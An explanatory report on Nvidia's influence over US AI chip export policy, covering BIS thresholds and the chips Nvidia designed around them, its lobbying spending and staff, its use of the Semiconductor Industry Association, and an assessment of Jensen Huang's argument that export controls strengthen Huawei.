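# Nvidia's political influence on AI chip and compute policy

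## Why Nvidia's sales depend on decisions in Washington

Nvidia is an American company that designs most of the chips that other companies use to train and run advanced artificial intelligence. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, about double that of a year earlier, and $107.6 billion of it came from data centres. The US government decides which countries and buyers can get Nvidia's more powerful chips, and it has changed those limits several times since 2022. Each change opens or closes part of Nvidia's market, so the company has good reason to try to influence the rules. Officials also need Nvidia's help, because it holds the sales records and engineering knowledge that they rely on for enforcement.

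### What an AI accelerator does

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a chip built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. A modern model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and using it mostly involves multiplying tables of numbers. An ordinary computer's central processor handles a few complicated tasks at a time, while a graphics processing unit (GPU) does thousands of simple calculations at once. GPUs were designed for drawing images, but this ability also suits them to AI.

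To train a model, a developer runs text or other data through it, measures how far the output misses, adjusts the weights slightly and repeats the process an enormous number of times. A single chip would need centuries to train one of the largest models and could not hold all of its weights in memory, so developers split the job across thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Serving a finished model to users, called inference, takes far less work per request, but requests keep coming, and the chip has to reread the weights from memory for nearly every word it produces. A chip's usefulness therefore depends on how fast it calculates, reads its memory and exchanges data with other chips. US regulators have limited some of these properties but not others.

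The largest AI supercomputer in March 2025 was Colossus, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers 500 systems. Colossus used 200,000 AI chips and required 300 megawatts of power, as much as 250,000 households. Its hardware cost $7 billion, or about $35,000 per chip. Since 2019, the performance of such machines had doubled every nine months, while their cost and power needs had doubled every year.

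### Nvidia's share of the market

In 2025 the press often put Nvidia's market share at over 90 per cent. Current estimates are lower and vary with what is counted. *Why is Nvidia king of the AI chip hill* (Koh, 2026) cites industry estimates of around 80 per cent of the world market for high-end data-centre chips. *Nvidia’s leadership shakeup could cost the company’s chip dominance* (Marketplace, 2026) gives a range of 70 to 90 per cent and reports a decline over the past year or so. *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (Hindustan Times, 2026) puts the share at about three-fifths when measured by computing power.

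Computing power is the better measure for a discussion of AI policy, since governments care more about what chips can do than what they cost. The research organisation Epoch AI converts every chip into "H100-equivalents" by dividing its peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calls this an imperfect proxy, because real performance can differ from the specification. Counting by revenue, however, makes Nvidia look larger, because its sales include a profit margin of about 75 per cent of revenue before operating costs. Google designs its own accelerators, called TPUs, and has mostly used them itself, paying suppliers such as Broadcom for the hardware.

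Nvidia's share is probably still falling. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* reports that the computing power of Google's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of two million H100s. Nvidia's revenue rose by 20 per cent over roughly the same period. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces A New Challenge* reports that JPMorgan puts Nvidia's share of future computing agreements with leading AI developers at 39 per cent, compared with more than 80 per cent in 2023–2025.

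Customers have stayed with Nvidia partly because of software. Developers program its chips with CUDA, Nvidia's own set of tools, and Koh notes that a firm with all its code on CUDA finds switching a nuisance, even when other hardware is cheaper or faster. This hold may be weakening too. One AI developer told JPMorgan that moving models to chips from AMD, Nvidia's nearest rival in GPUs, now took three days instead of six to twelve months, because AI models did the engineering. That is only one customer's experience, and Nvidia is still by far the largest supplier.

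### From design to data centre

Nvidia designs its chips, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) prints the circuits onto silicon wafers using machines from suppliers such as the Dutch firm ASML. The finished processor then goes into a package with stacks of high-bandwidth memory from a few specialised makers such as SK Hynix of South Korea. Epoch AI separately estimates how much of the world's supply of wafers, packaging and memory AI chips consume.

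Server makers such as Foxconn, Dell and Supermicro build the packaged chips into servers. Some servers go straight to large cloud companies, while others pass through distributors or go to neoclouds, companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius that mainly rent out AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent early in 2024.

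A chip may change owners several times after Nvidia sells it, and its final user may be a customer who rents access to it remotely. Rules that apply only to the first sale don't cover these later transfers and rentals.

### How US export controls work

Export controls are US rules that forbid sending listed goods to listed places or buyers without government permission. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. For chips, BIS publishes a technical description, usually a performance threshold, and a list of countries. A company must apply for an export licence to sell a chip that meets the description to a customer in one of those countries, and BIS can refuse the licence, grant it, or grant it with conditions. BIS also keeps a separate list of firms and institutions, and exports to them need a licence for a wider range of goods.

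U.S. export controls apply to chips that never enter the United States. TSMC makes Nvidia's processors in Taiwan, but the U.S. government claims authority over certain foreign-made goods that depend on American technology or software, including advanced AI chips.

Congress has left most decisions about chip exports to the executive branch. US law lets the Commerce Department block or permit advanced chip exports without congressional input, according to a Reuters report in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also act without issuing a new general rule. In August 2022 it told Nvidia by letter that the company would need a licence to sell its two best accelerators, the A100 and the H100, to China. It used the same method for a weaker chip, the H20, in April 2025. On 17 November 2026, the department said it would restrict shipments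 of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and other South-East Asian countries.

Under this arrangement, the president and a few officials can close a market to Nvidia within days, and can reopen it just as quickly if someone persuades them to. A statute would be much harder to reverse, so Nvidia has a large stake in the three chip bills that Congress was considering in early December 2026.

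### The controls of 2022 and 2023, and the chips Nvidia designed around them

BIS issued its first general rule on AI chips on 7 October 2022. It scored each chip by multiplying the number of operations the chip can perform per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. The A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992, above the BIS limit of 4,800. A chip over the limit needed a licence only if it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. BIS included the second condition to target large training clusters, where chips spend much of their time passing results to each other.

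Nvidia responded within weeks by offering Chinese customers the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data more slowly, at 400 gigabytes per second. The H800, a version of the H100 with similarly slowed links, followed in 2023. Nvidia could legally sell both chips in China without a licence. The slower links were a disadvantage in the largest training runs but mattered much less in smaller jobs.

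On 17 October 2023 BIS closed that route by dropping the condition on data exchange, so that a score of 4,800 was enough by itself to require a licence. It also introduced performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to stop companies from avoiding the rule by splitting a powerful design into several small chips. BIS created a band below the main limit in which sellers had to notify it before shipping. It also extended the licence requirement to more than 40 further countries and to companies headquartered in China, wherever they bought.

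Nvidia responded this time with the H20, which fell below both thresholds for the intermediate band. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 2,368, and the first threshold was a score of 2,400. The second threshold, for chips with the H20's score, was a density of 3.2, and the H20's density is about 2.9.

| Chip | Score | Data exchange (gigabytes per second) | Position for sales to China |
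|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence needed since August 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No licence needed until the 2023 rule |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Licence needed since August 2022 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | No licence needed until the 2023 rule |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No licence needed until April 2025 |

The H20's performance score is about 15 per cent of the H100's, but its memory is larger and faster, at 4 terabytes per second against 3.35, and neither rule limited memory speed. The H20 was therefore poor for training but rather good for running finished models, a use that mattered more to the industry in 2025 than when BIS drafted its thresholds.

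People who favour tight controls regard these redesigns as evasion. But Nvidia kept to the letter of the rules, and engineers can see from a published threshold exactly how powerful a chip may be. Each redesign took Nvidia months or less, while BIS took a year to revise its first rule and another eighteen months to cover the H20.

### Why chips look governable

Export controls are the most developed form of compute governance, which means steering AI development by monitoring, allocating or restricting the computing hardware it needs. Hardware is easier to control than algorithms or trained models, which anyone can easily copy and send across a border in minutes. Chips are physical objects, and a frontier developer needs tens of thousands of them in buildings that draw as much electricity as a city, so a site like Colossus is hard to hide.

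Chips can also be counted, at least roughly. Epoch AI estimates sales from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports, and most of its 90 per cent confidence intervals span a factor of about two. A regulator with access to the sellers' own books could count much more precisely. Just five designers that Epoch AI tracks (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) account for the large majority of the world's AI computing power, and most of them depend on TSMC. People disagree about whether it helps or hurts that Nvidia is so much larger than the other four.

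It is easier to count what a company has sold than to know where the goods are now. A server worth several hundred thousand dollars fits in a van. The Standard also describes Chinese companies that, instead of importing chips, rent computing power from data centres abroad equipped with Nvidia's hardware. The argument that governments can control compute because chips are physical objects is therefore strongest for large clusters with known owners, and weaker for small shipments and rented computing power.

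### What China is worth to Nvidia

Before the controls tightened, China was one of Nvidia's main markets. Colette Kress, the company's finance chief, told investors in 2023 that China had historically supplied 20 to 25 per cent of data-centre revenue. In the fiscal year to January 2025, Nvidia reported $17.1 billion from China and Hong Kong across all its products, about 13 per cent of its total revenue. That revenue had grown since the first controls, but sales elsewhere had grown faster.

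After the licence requirement for the H20 took effect, Nvidia recorded no H20 revenue from China in the quarter to July 2025, although Washington had begun to issue licences (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia still led the Chinese market for that calendar year, with about 2.2 million accelerator cards and a 55 per cent share, according to figures from the research firm IDC reported in The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. Chinese makers had nearly 41 per cent, and Huawei alone shipped about 812,000 chips. These figures count all cards equally, regardless of performance.

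By August 2026 Nvidia described its revenue from chip sales to Chinese data centres as near zero. Its later forecast of $130 billion in revenue for the quarter to January 2027 assumes no data-centre computing revenue from China, according to a company statement quoted in Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026). Nvidia still sells less-advanced chips to the region, and the reporter Maggie Eastland puts those sales at $2.4 billion in the three months to October 2026, about 2 per cent of Nvidia's revenue.

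Huang cites a much larger figure. On a 2025 earnings call he complained that China's $50 billion AI market was "effectively closed to U.S. industry", as The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* recounts. That is his own estimate of the whole market, which he has an interest in opening, and Nvidia would have had to share it with Huawei and others. Fifty billion dollars is 23 per cent of the $216 billion in revenue that Business Today's *Nvidia after Jensen Huang* gives for Nvidia's fiscal year 2026, and about 11 per cent of the company's annual revenue at its latest quarterly rate. China would be a large market for Nvidia, but the company has more than doubled its revenue in a year almost without China.

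U.S. approval alone does not guarantee Nvidia's sales in China. After the Trump administration approved sales of the stronger H200, the Chinese government restricted purchases of some H200 products, according to an August 2026 Nvidia filing cited by The Korea Times.

Nvidia also has money at stake in rules that concern other countries. According to NDTV Profit, JPMorgan found that the share of Nvidia's revenue billed to addresses in Singapore rose from 8 to 22 per cent in the years after the controls began, before the company stopped publishing the figure in July 2025. Chips may not end up at the billing address, and the rise does not prove that they went to China. But Chinese companies do rent Nvidia's chips in South-East Asian data centres. When a bill in Congress proposed letting the Commerce Department regulate such rentals, Nvidia warned in July 2026 of "a material impact on our business".

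## Nvidia's lobbying staff, spending and trade associations

Nvidia spent only $90,000 on federal lobbying in 2022, the year BIS first restricted its chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026, it spent $2.15 million. Both figures come from reports required by US law, which are the most reliable record of Nvidia's political work but cover only part of it.

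### What the lobbying reports contain

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a company with its own lobbyists must report to Congress every quarter. The report gives the company's total lobbying spending, names the lobbyists and their earlier government jobs, and lists the issues and bills they worked on and the government bodies they lobbied. The company doesn't have to disclose which officials its lobbyists met, how much it spent on each bill, or whether it supported or opposed the bill. Outside lobbying firms file separate reports on the fees they earn from each client.

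For the first quarter of 2026, Nvidia (2026) reported spending $1.29 million. Its lobbyists contacted both houses of Congress, four departments (Commerce, Treasury, Energy and Defense) and several White House bodies, including the National Security Council. The report covers trade, energy, labour and competition, the computer industry and defence, but it names bills only under trade:

- the Chip Security Act, which would require checks on where exported chips are
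- the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress review chip sales to China
- the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to chips that customers rent over the internet
- the annual defence bill, which Congress passes every year and often uses to carry other measures.

Nvidia's report for the previous quarter, which Quiver Quantitative reproduces, also lists the Chip Security Act and the defence bill. Nvidia lobbies on quantum computing and workforce policy too, but every bill it lists could limit where its chips go.

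A bill's presence on the list shows only that the company lobbied on it. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) warns readers not to infer support or opposition from these lists. For example, Nvidia and the AI developer Anthropic both reported lobbying on the AI OVERWATCH Act, though they publicly disagree about chip exports.

The totals also depend on which definition of lobbying a company picks. OpenAI and Anthropic use the one in the disclosure law. Nvidia uses section 162(e) of the tax code, which sets out the lobbying costs that a business can't deduct from its taxable income. The tax definition is broader in that it includes lobbying of state governments and appeals to the public about legislation. But within the executive branch it mainly covers contacts with White House staff, cabinet members and their immediate deputies. Time that Nvidia's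 staff spend discussing a draft rule with lower-ranking BIS officials may therefore not count.

### Spending since 2022

Most of the growth in Nvidia's lobbying spending came in 2025. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026), citing a Bloomberg count, reports $640,000 for 2024 and $4.9 million for 2025. The 2025 figure matches Nvidia's own reports. The trade site Legis1 puts the first three quarters at $3.46 million, and the fourth-quarter report adds $1.46 million. The figure for 2023 is much less reliable. Legis1 mentions about $350,000 a year before 2025 without specifying the years, and that can't be right for 2024.

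*OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (The Next Web, 2026) reports lobbying spending for the second quarter of 2026, and *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (Infobae, 2026) reports it for the third quarter.

| Period | Federal lobbying spending | Lobbyists | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $90,000 | 4 | CBS News |
| 2023 | about $350,000 (uncertain) | – | Legis1 |
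| 2024 | $640,000 | – | *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* |
| 2025 | $4.9 million | 34 | *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*; CBS News |
| January–March 2026 | $1.29 million | 5 in-house | Nvidia |
| April–June 2026 | $1.25 million | – | The Next Web |
| July–September 2026 | $2.15 million | – | Infobae |

Nvidia thus spent $4.69 million in the first nine months of 2026, almost as much as in all of 2025. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, has higher totals of $6 million for 2025 and $6.04 million for 2026 so far, according to Infobae. The group probably added the outside firms' reports to Nvidia's, which would count some of the money twice, since a company's own total should already include what it pays outside firms. Infobae attributes a similar gap in the group's quarterly total to accounting methods. Different methods make companies hard to compare, but they can't explain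 why the same reported amounts would add up to a higher total.

### Staff and outside firms

CBS News misleadingly describes Nvidia's 4 lobbyists in 2022 and 34 in 2025 as being on the company's payroll. O'Dwyer's *Nvidia Targets DC* (2025) reported that Nvidia registered to lobby for itself only in spring 2025, and the campaign group Issue One found that it had no federal lobbyists in July 2022. The four in 2022 therefore most likely worked for outside firms that Nvidia hired, perhaps late in the year. Most of the 34 in 2025 were also outsiders, because Nvidia's own team had five members.

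Ned Finkle, who led that team in 2025, had been at Nvidia for 23 years. The other four had worked in government, for both parties. During Donald Trump's first term, Stewart Barber worked in the White House and Zachary Isakowitz in the Treasury. Isakowitz was later legislative director for Michael McCaul, a senior Republican on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which handles export controls. Flynn Rico-Johnson worked for Democrats in both houses of Congress, and David Shahoulian was a Democratic counsel on the House Judiciary Committee and then an official in the Biden administration.

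The largest outside team in the available records belongs to the law and lobbying firm Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck. According to Legis1, its registration added ten lobbyists, including a former chief of staff to the House Democratic leader. Brownstein told Congress that it worked on international trade in semiconductors, Bloomberg Government reports. BGR Government Affairs supplied five more people, and Nvidia has also used Tiber Creek Group. The Vogel Group also registered, and U.S. Senate (2025) records show that it received $40,000 for the third quarter of 2025. Congress.wiki lists $320,000 across four reports from another firm, The Nickles Group.

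In June 2026 Nvidia hired Bruce Andrews to run government affairs in Washington. He had done the same job at Intel and had been a Commerce Department official under Barack Obama. Andrews reports to Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia hires veteran lobbyist Bruce Andrews to head government affairs*. Teter is thus the executive responsible for lobbying, though he works from Nvidia's California headquarters and others run the Washington office. Lawmakers questioned Teter and chief executive Jensen Huang in early December 2026, then complained that neither man accepted responsibility for export compliance, according to Cyprus Mail's *US lawmakers question Nvidia’s export control oversight after lawyer interview* (2026).

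### Nvidia beside other technology companies

Nvidia still spends much less on lobbying than the largest technology companies. The 2025 figures below come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, except Anthropic's. Anthropic's 2025 figure and most of the figures for the second quarter of 2026 come from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

| Company | 2025 | April–June 2026 |
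|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.3 million | $5.99 million |
| Microsoft | $9.4 million | $2.69 million |
| Nvidia | $4.9 million | $1.25 million |
| Anthropic | $3.1 million | $1.97 million |
| OpenAI | nearly $3 million | $1.2 million |

Anthropic, a far smaller company, spent over 50% more than Nvidia on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter, Nvidia reported $2.15 million and Anthropic $2.11 million, but the companies use different definitions of lobbying, so the difference is too small to show which spent more.

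Nvidia also has fewer lobbyists than Alphabet, Google's parent company, or Meta. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) reports that Alphabet paid for 111 in the second quarter of 2026 and Meta for 86. The advocacy group Public Citizen counted 3,570 federal lobbyists who worked on AI in 2025, according to Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026), so Nvidia's 34 were about 1 per cent of them. But Meta's lobbyists also have to cover child safety, privacy, energy and many other issues, while Nvidia can concentrate on a few trade bills and the small number of officials who decide on chip exports.

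### What the reports leave out

The law counts people as lobbyists only if they make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least a fifth of their working time for that employer or client on lobbying over three months. A chief executive can therefore meet the president without being named in any lobbying report. On 3 December 2025, Huang discussed export controls with Trump and then met Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee behind closed doors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia’s CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). Nvidia's quarterly lobbying total may include part of the cost of an executive's time, but readers couldn't identify the meetings from it.

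The quarterly totals also exclude general public relations, gifts to think tanks and campaign donations. In August 2026, Nvidia filed papers for a political action committee, a fund that collects money from employees, gives it to candidates and reports to the Federal Election Commission. Eligible employees can each contribute up to $5,000 a year, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Washington Influence With New PAC As AI Regulations Loom* (2026).

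Pressure on critics does not appear in the reports either. In August 2025 Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative-leaning think tank, posted that Nvidia was "arming China's military". Hammond says the company then emailed his boss to complain that the organisation was not living up to its pro-innovation ideals, and offered a meeting between Teter and its top lawyer, according to Hindustan Times' *He Was Jensen Huang’s ‘Pit Bull’ in D.C. Now He’s Playing Defense*.

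### The Semiconductor Industry Association

Nvidia also lobbies through the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents the large American chip companies in Washington. Teter has sat on its board since 2018. The SIA spent $1.8 million on lobbying in 2025, the most in its history, and the Commerce Department was its main target.

Money spent through a trade association can do more for a company than the same money spent on its own lobbying. When Nvidia asks for looser controls, officials can discount the request because Nvidia would profit. The same request from the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) comes in the name of the whole industry, including Nvidia's competitors, and all the members share the cost. The member with the most at stake can also often decide the content of a letter on AI chip exports, because companies that make little from AI chips have no strong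 reason to fight over the wording.

CBS News reports that Teter used the SIA in this way. A former SIA official said Teter "came to really dominate the association" and that its statements came to echo Nvidia's. The official also said Nvidia struck out a conciliatory line acknowledging officials' national security concerns. Other sources said Teter was in regular contact with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and with Jeff Kessler, who runs BIS, sometimes several times a day. One former Commerce official said people inside the department believed that Nvidia's success had replaced national security as the priority.

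Nearly all of these sources are anonymous, and several are former officials who clashed with Teter or disliked his methods. Nvidia replied that he is "forthright and engages in respectful back-and-forth" on issues critical to the company. The SIA and the Commerce Department did not respond. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations confirmed on the record that the SIA has strongly opposed bills to tighten chip controls, but did not say that Teter was the cause. Other SIA members had their own reasons to oppose the bills. AMD, for example, also wants to sell AI chips in China, and in August 2025 the White House agreed to let both companies do so in return for 15 per cent of the proceeds. The account of Teter's dominance is plausible, but the SIA might have opposed the bills without him.

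The former SIA official recalled that people grew frustrated with the association because it just repeated Nvidia's views. Officials who believe this have little reason to treat its letters as the industry's view.

CBS News also says that Teter helped run a lobbying effort of nearly $10.5 million, but gives no breakdown. That total covers several years or more than one organisation, and isn't Nvidia's lobbying spending for a single year. Nvidia and the SIA together spent only $6.7 million in 2025, and the SIA alone would have needed about six years to spend $10.5 million, even at its record rate. The total could be Nvidia's own spending from 2022 to September 2026, which adds up to about $10.7 million if the doubtful figure for 2023 is right. It could also be both organisations' spending from January 2025 to June 2026, which would be about $10.2 million if the SIA kept up its 2025 pace.

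Nvidia's lobbying report gives a single total, so it does not show the company's payments to the SIA. A shareholder resolution published by ICCR, a coalition of investors, urges Nvidia to disclose more, noting that Intel and Qualcomm report annually to shareholders on the trade association payments used for lobbying.

### Why spending is a weak measure of influence

Nvidia's record quarterly lobbying spending, $2.15 million, is less than three minutes of its revenue at the latest rate. At its usual margin, the company made about $12.8 billion in gross profit on its $17.1 billion of sales in China and Hong Kong in the year to January 2025. The $4.9 million it spent on lobbying in 2025 would pay for itself if it raised the chance of keeping one year of that business by 1 in 2,600. Nvidia would therefore have good reason to lobby even if it expected to lose nearly every time, so its spending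 is weak evidence of how often it wins.

Nvidia's lobbying budget grew more than sevenfold in 2025, the same year the Trump administration withdrew limits on exports to much of the world and then allowed some sales to China. A new president had also taken office that January, with different advisers and a liking for deals, and Huang met him repeatedly. The lobbying may have helped, but its effect can't be separated from those of the election and the meetings using the budget figures. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* nonetheless presents such changes as rewards for big spenders.

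In other cases, high lobbying spending did not prevent restrictions. Anthropic spent more on lobbying than Nvidia in the second quarter of 2026, when, according to Axios, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic. The department also announced restrictions on Nvidia's shipments to South-East Asia less than two months after the end of Nvidia's most expensive quarter of lobbying.

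## Nvidia's argument that export controls backfire

Jensen Huang's main argument against export controls is that they help the Chinese chip industry more than they hurt Chinese AI. If Chinese companies can't buy Nvidia's chips, he says, they will buy Huawei's, and Huawei will use the money and experience to build better chips and sell them around the world. The argument has probably influenced policy. Chris McGuire writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the Trump administration decided in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China partly out of worry about Huawei, though he thinks that worry is mistaken.

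### The argument in Huang's words

Huang is really making five claims, and some could be true even if others are false.

- Controls don't slow Chinese AI. People had predicted a setback, Huang said on 3 December 2025, and it "absolutely has not happened", according to the transcript in CSIS's *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025).
- Controls give Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Protecting them from American competition "only strengthens them abroad and weakens America’s position", he told investors on a 2025 earnings call, as The Korea Times recounts.
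- Sales keep Chinese developers on Nvidia's software. "50% of the AI developers are in China," he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026. "The United States should not give that up."
- Lost sales make America poorer. Exports "generate revenues for the country", bring in taxes and create jobs, he said in May 2026, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*. A common extension of this claim is that revenue from China also pays for American research into the next generation of chips.
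- A Chinese hardware standard would spread to other countries. Once China has its own chips and software, it will "export it as quickly as you could imagine", he said at the December 2025 event.

Huang put the argument more cautiously when Congress questioned him a year later. In his statement to House members on 1 December 2026 (*'I take full responsibility'*), he still warned that controls could give Huawei "a protected home market to build scale", but added that "national security must set the boundaries" on sales. Two days later, he told senators only that the world's AI infrastructure should use American technology, and no longer followed that principle with the warning about Huawei (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

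### How a ban could help Huawei

David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI in 2025, also favoured limited sales to China. He argued that selling weaker Nvidia chips there would take sales from Huawei, while American companies kept the best chips for themselves.

This argument is reasonable because a chipmaker needs large orders to pay for factories and research, and demanding customers to find the faults in its software. A ban forces engineers at Alibaba or Tencent to make Huawei's products work, when they would otherwise have little reason to put up with an inferior chip and awkward tools. Every fault they fix makes the products easier for the next customer to use. Tech Policy Press published a version of this argument from outside Nvidia, describing how Huawei expanded its research and production as Chinese customers lost confidence in American supplies. It notes that Huawei executives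 openly credit US policy for part of the change.

Nvidia's argument works best for chips good enough to compete with Huawei's, which are also the ones that add most to China's computing power. In December 2025, Huang rejected the idea of selling China weakened chips, telling reporters that the Chinese "won't accept that", according to the Los Angeles Times. If he is right, Washington can't take customers away from Huawei without substantially helping Chinese AI developers.

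### Whether Chinese developers have enough chips

Chinese AI has improved under the controls. In December 2025 Huang said that the best American models were only about six months ahead, and that China was well ahead in open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt. This progress is weak evidence that controls don't work, because Chinese developers never had to do without Nvidia's chips. They bought H800s and then H20s legally, and Nvidia still had 55 per cent of the Chinese market in 2025.

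Chinese firms also rented chips abroad. Overseas data centres supplied about 30 per cent of the AI computing power available to them in 2026, according to an estimate in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. The historian Chris Miller puts the share at a fifth in *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem*. He adds that Michael Kratsios, who directs science policy at the White House, thinks the Chinese developer Moonshot probably trained part of its K3 model on Nvidia chips in Thailand.

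The developers complain of a shortage of computing power. DeepSeek has repeatedly called it the company's biggest constraint, including in a technical paper of December 2025, according to McGuire. When the US restricted overseas rentals in November 2026, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the loss of access "sets everyone back in China". Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its data-centre plans. These statements are some evidence of a shortage because executives usually try to reassure investors, although a company that has fallen behind may like to blame the controls for its own mistakes. The Straits Times reports that buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips.

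All this is hard to reconcile with Huang's statement in May 2026 that China has "all the chips they need". He took China's lack of interest in Nvidia's chips as proof, but the Chinese government restricted purchases of the H200, while the companies that wanted to train models were still looking for more chips.

The controls have therefore probably slowed Chinese AI, though nobody knows by how much. *Jensen Huang’s Offense Wasn’t Infidelity*, a Hindustan Times editorial in favour of the controls, cites an estimate that the November restrictions could cut the expected growth of China's AI computing capacity by a third.

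### How much Huawei can make

Huang said in December 2025 that China would soon catch up in semiconductors because its industry was doubling every year while the industry elsewhere grew by 20 to 30 per cent. His conclusion follows if those rates are right. A company with 5 per cent of its rival's output that doubles every year would catch up in six to seven years if the rival grew by 25 per cent a year. But the slower rate covers the whole chip industry outside China, including chips for cars and washing machines. Nvidia's revenue roughly doubled in the year to October 2026, and a smaller company that also doubled every year would not catch up if Nvidia kept growing at that rate.

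McGuire compared Nvidia's and Huawei's published plans and estimated how many chips each could make. He found that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best in 2025, and expected them to be seventeen times as powerful by late 2027. According to Huawei's plans, its main chips for 2026 would perform fewer operations per second than the Ascend 910C, its best chip of 2025.

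Manufacturing explains much of the gap. US controls stop Huawei from using TSMC's factories, so it relies on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. US and allied controls also keep the best chipmaking machines out of China, and SMIC has not been able to mass-produce chips on processes more advanced than the 7-nanometre one, which Nvidia last used for the A100 in 2020. Smaller processes fit more circuits on a chip and generally reduce the energy used for each calculation.

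Memory also limits Huawei's chip production. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that in 2025 Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, but expected it to finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because it lacked high-bandwidth memory. The US had put that memory under export control in December 2024.

Later estimates also put Huawei far behind. Citing the Institute for Progress, a think tank, David Feith told a Senate committee in June 2026 that Huawei would probably produce 1 to 2 per cent as much AI computing power as the United States that year. He added in his testimony, which the Hudson Institute published, that Huawei's newest chip still lagged behind Nvidia's H100 from 2022.

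| Estimate | Year | Huawei's output of computing power |
|---|---|---|
| McGuire, main case | 2025 | under 3% of Nvidia's |
| McGuire, high case | 2025 | about 5% of Nvidia's |
| Institute for Progress | 2026 | 1–2% of US output |
| McGuire, high case | 2027 | 2% of Nvidia's |
| Miller | 2027 | 4% of Nvidia's |

Critics of Nvidia have underestimated Huawei too. McGuire's high case assumed Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, which he called double the highest public estimates. IDC later reported that Huawei shipped about 812,000 that year. IDC's count may include weaker models, and some of the chips probably contained dies TSMC had made for Huawei illicitly in 2023 and 2024. Still, Huawei did better than most forecasters expected, and Miller's figure for 2027 is twice McGuire's high case. Even at Miller's figure, Huawei would produce about a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia.

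Huawei is short of chips, and a protected market mainly helps companies that are short of customers. SMIC, which makes chips for Huawei, was operating at 98 per cent of capacity in November 2026, according to The Straits Times. With its factories nearly full, another order from Alibaba would lengthen the queue without increasing output. The order may help fund a new factory, but SMIC would also need chipmaking machines to equip it.

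Beijing began promoting domestic chips long before the US restricted Nvidia's, and it would probably have protected Huawei somewhat even without US controls. But the controls seem to have made Chinese companies take the policy more seriously. Analysts told The Straits Times that the November restrictions would make domestic chips a priority for firms that had treated them as a back-up. A scholar who advises the Chinese government called the restrictions "a window period to grow ourselves".

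### An invented example

Suppose China makes 100 units of computing power in year 0. If the US allows sales, China also imports 60 units every year from year 0, and its own output grows by 40 per cent a year. Under a ban it imports nothing, but domestic chipmakers get all the orders and their output grows by 60 per cent a year.

| Year | New units with sales | New units under a ban | Total so far with sales | Total so far under a ban |
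|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 100 | 160 | 100 |
| 1 | 200 | 160 | 360 | 260 |
| 2 | 256 | 256 | 616 | 516 |
| 3 | 334 | 410 | 950 | 926 |
| 4 | 444 | 655 | 1,395 | 1,581 |

China gets the same number of new units under both policies in year 2, since 100 × 1.4² + 60 and 100 × 1.6² both equal 256. From year 3, China gets more each year under the ban. But chips last for several years, so the cumulative total matters too, and that is higher under the ban only from year 4.

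Small changes in the growth rate strongly affect whether and when the ban backfires. If the ban raises growth from 40 to only 45 per cent, China doesn't get more new units per year under the ban until year 5, or a higher cumulative total until year 7. If factories can't expand any faster, China loses 60 units every year and the ban never backfires.

Imports could also be much larger than the 60 units in the example. McGuire considers a case in which Nvidia sells China three million H200s in 2026, about 9 per cent of the computing power he expected Nvidia to produce that year. That would be roughly four and a half times his main estimate of Huawei's output. With imports of 450 units a year and the original growth rates, China gets more new units under the ban than without it only from year 5, and a higher total only from year 8.

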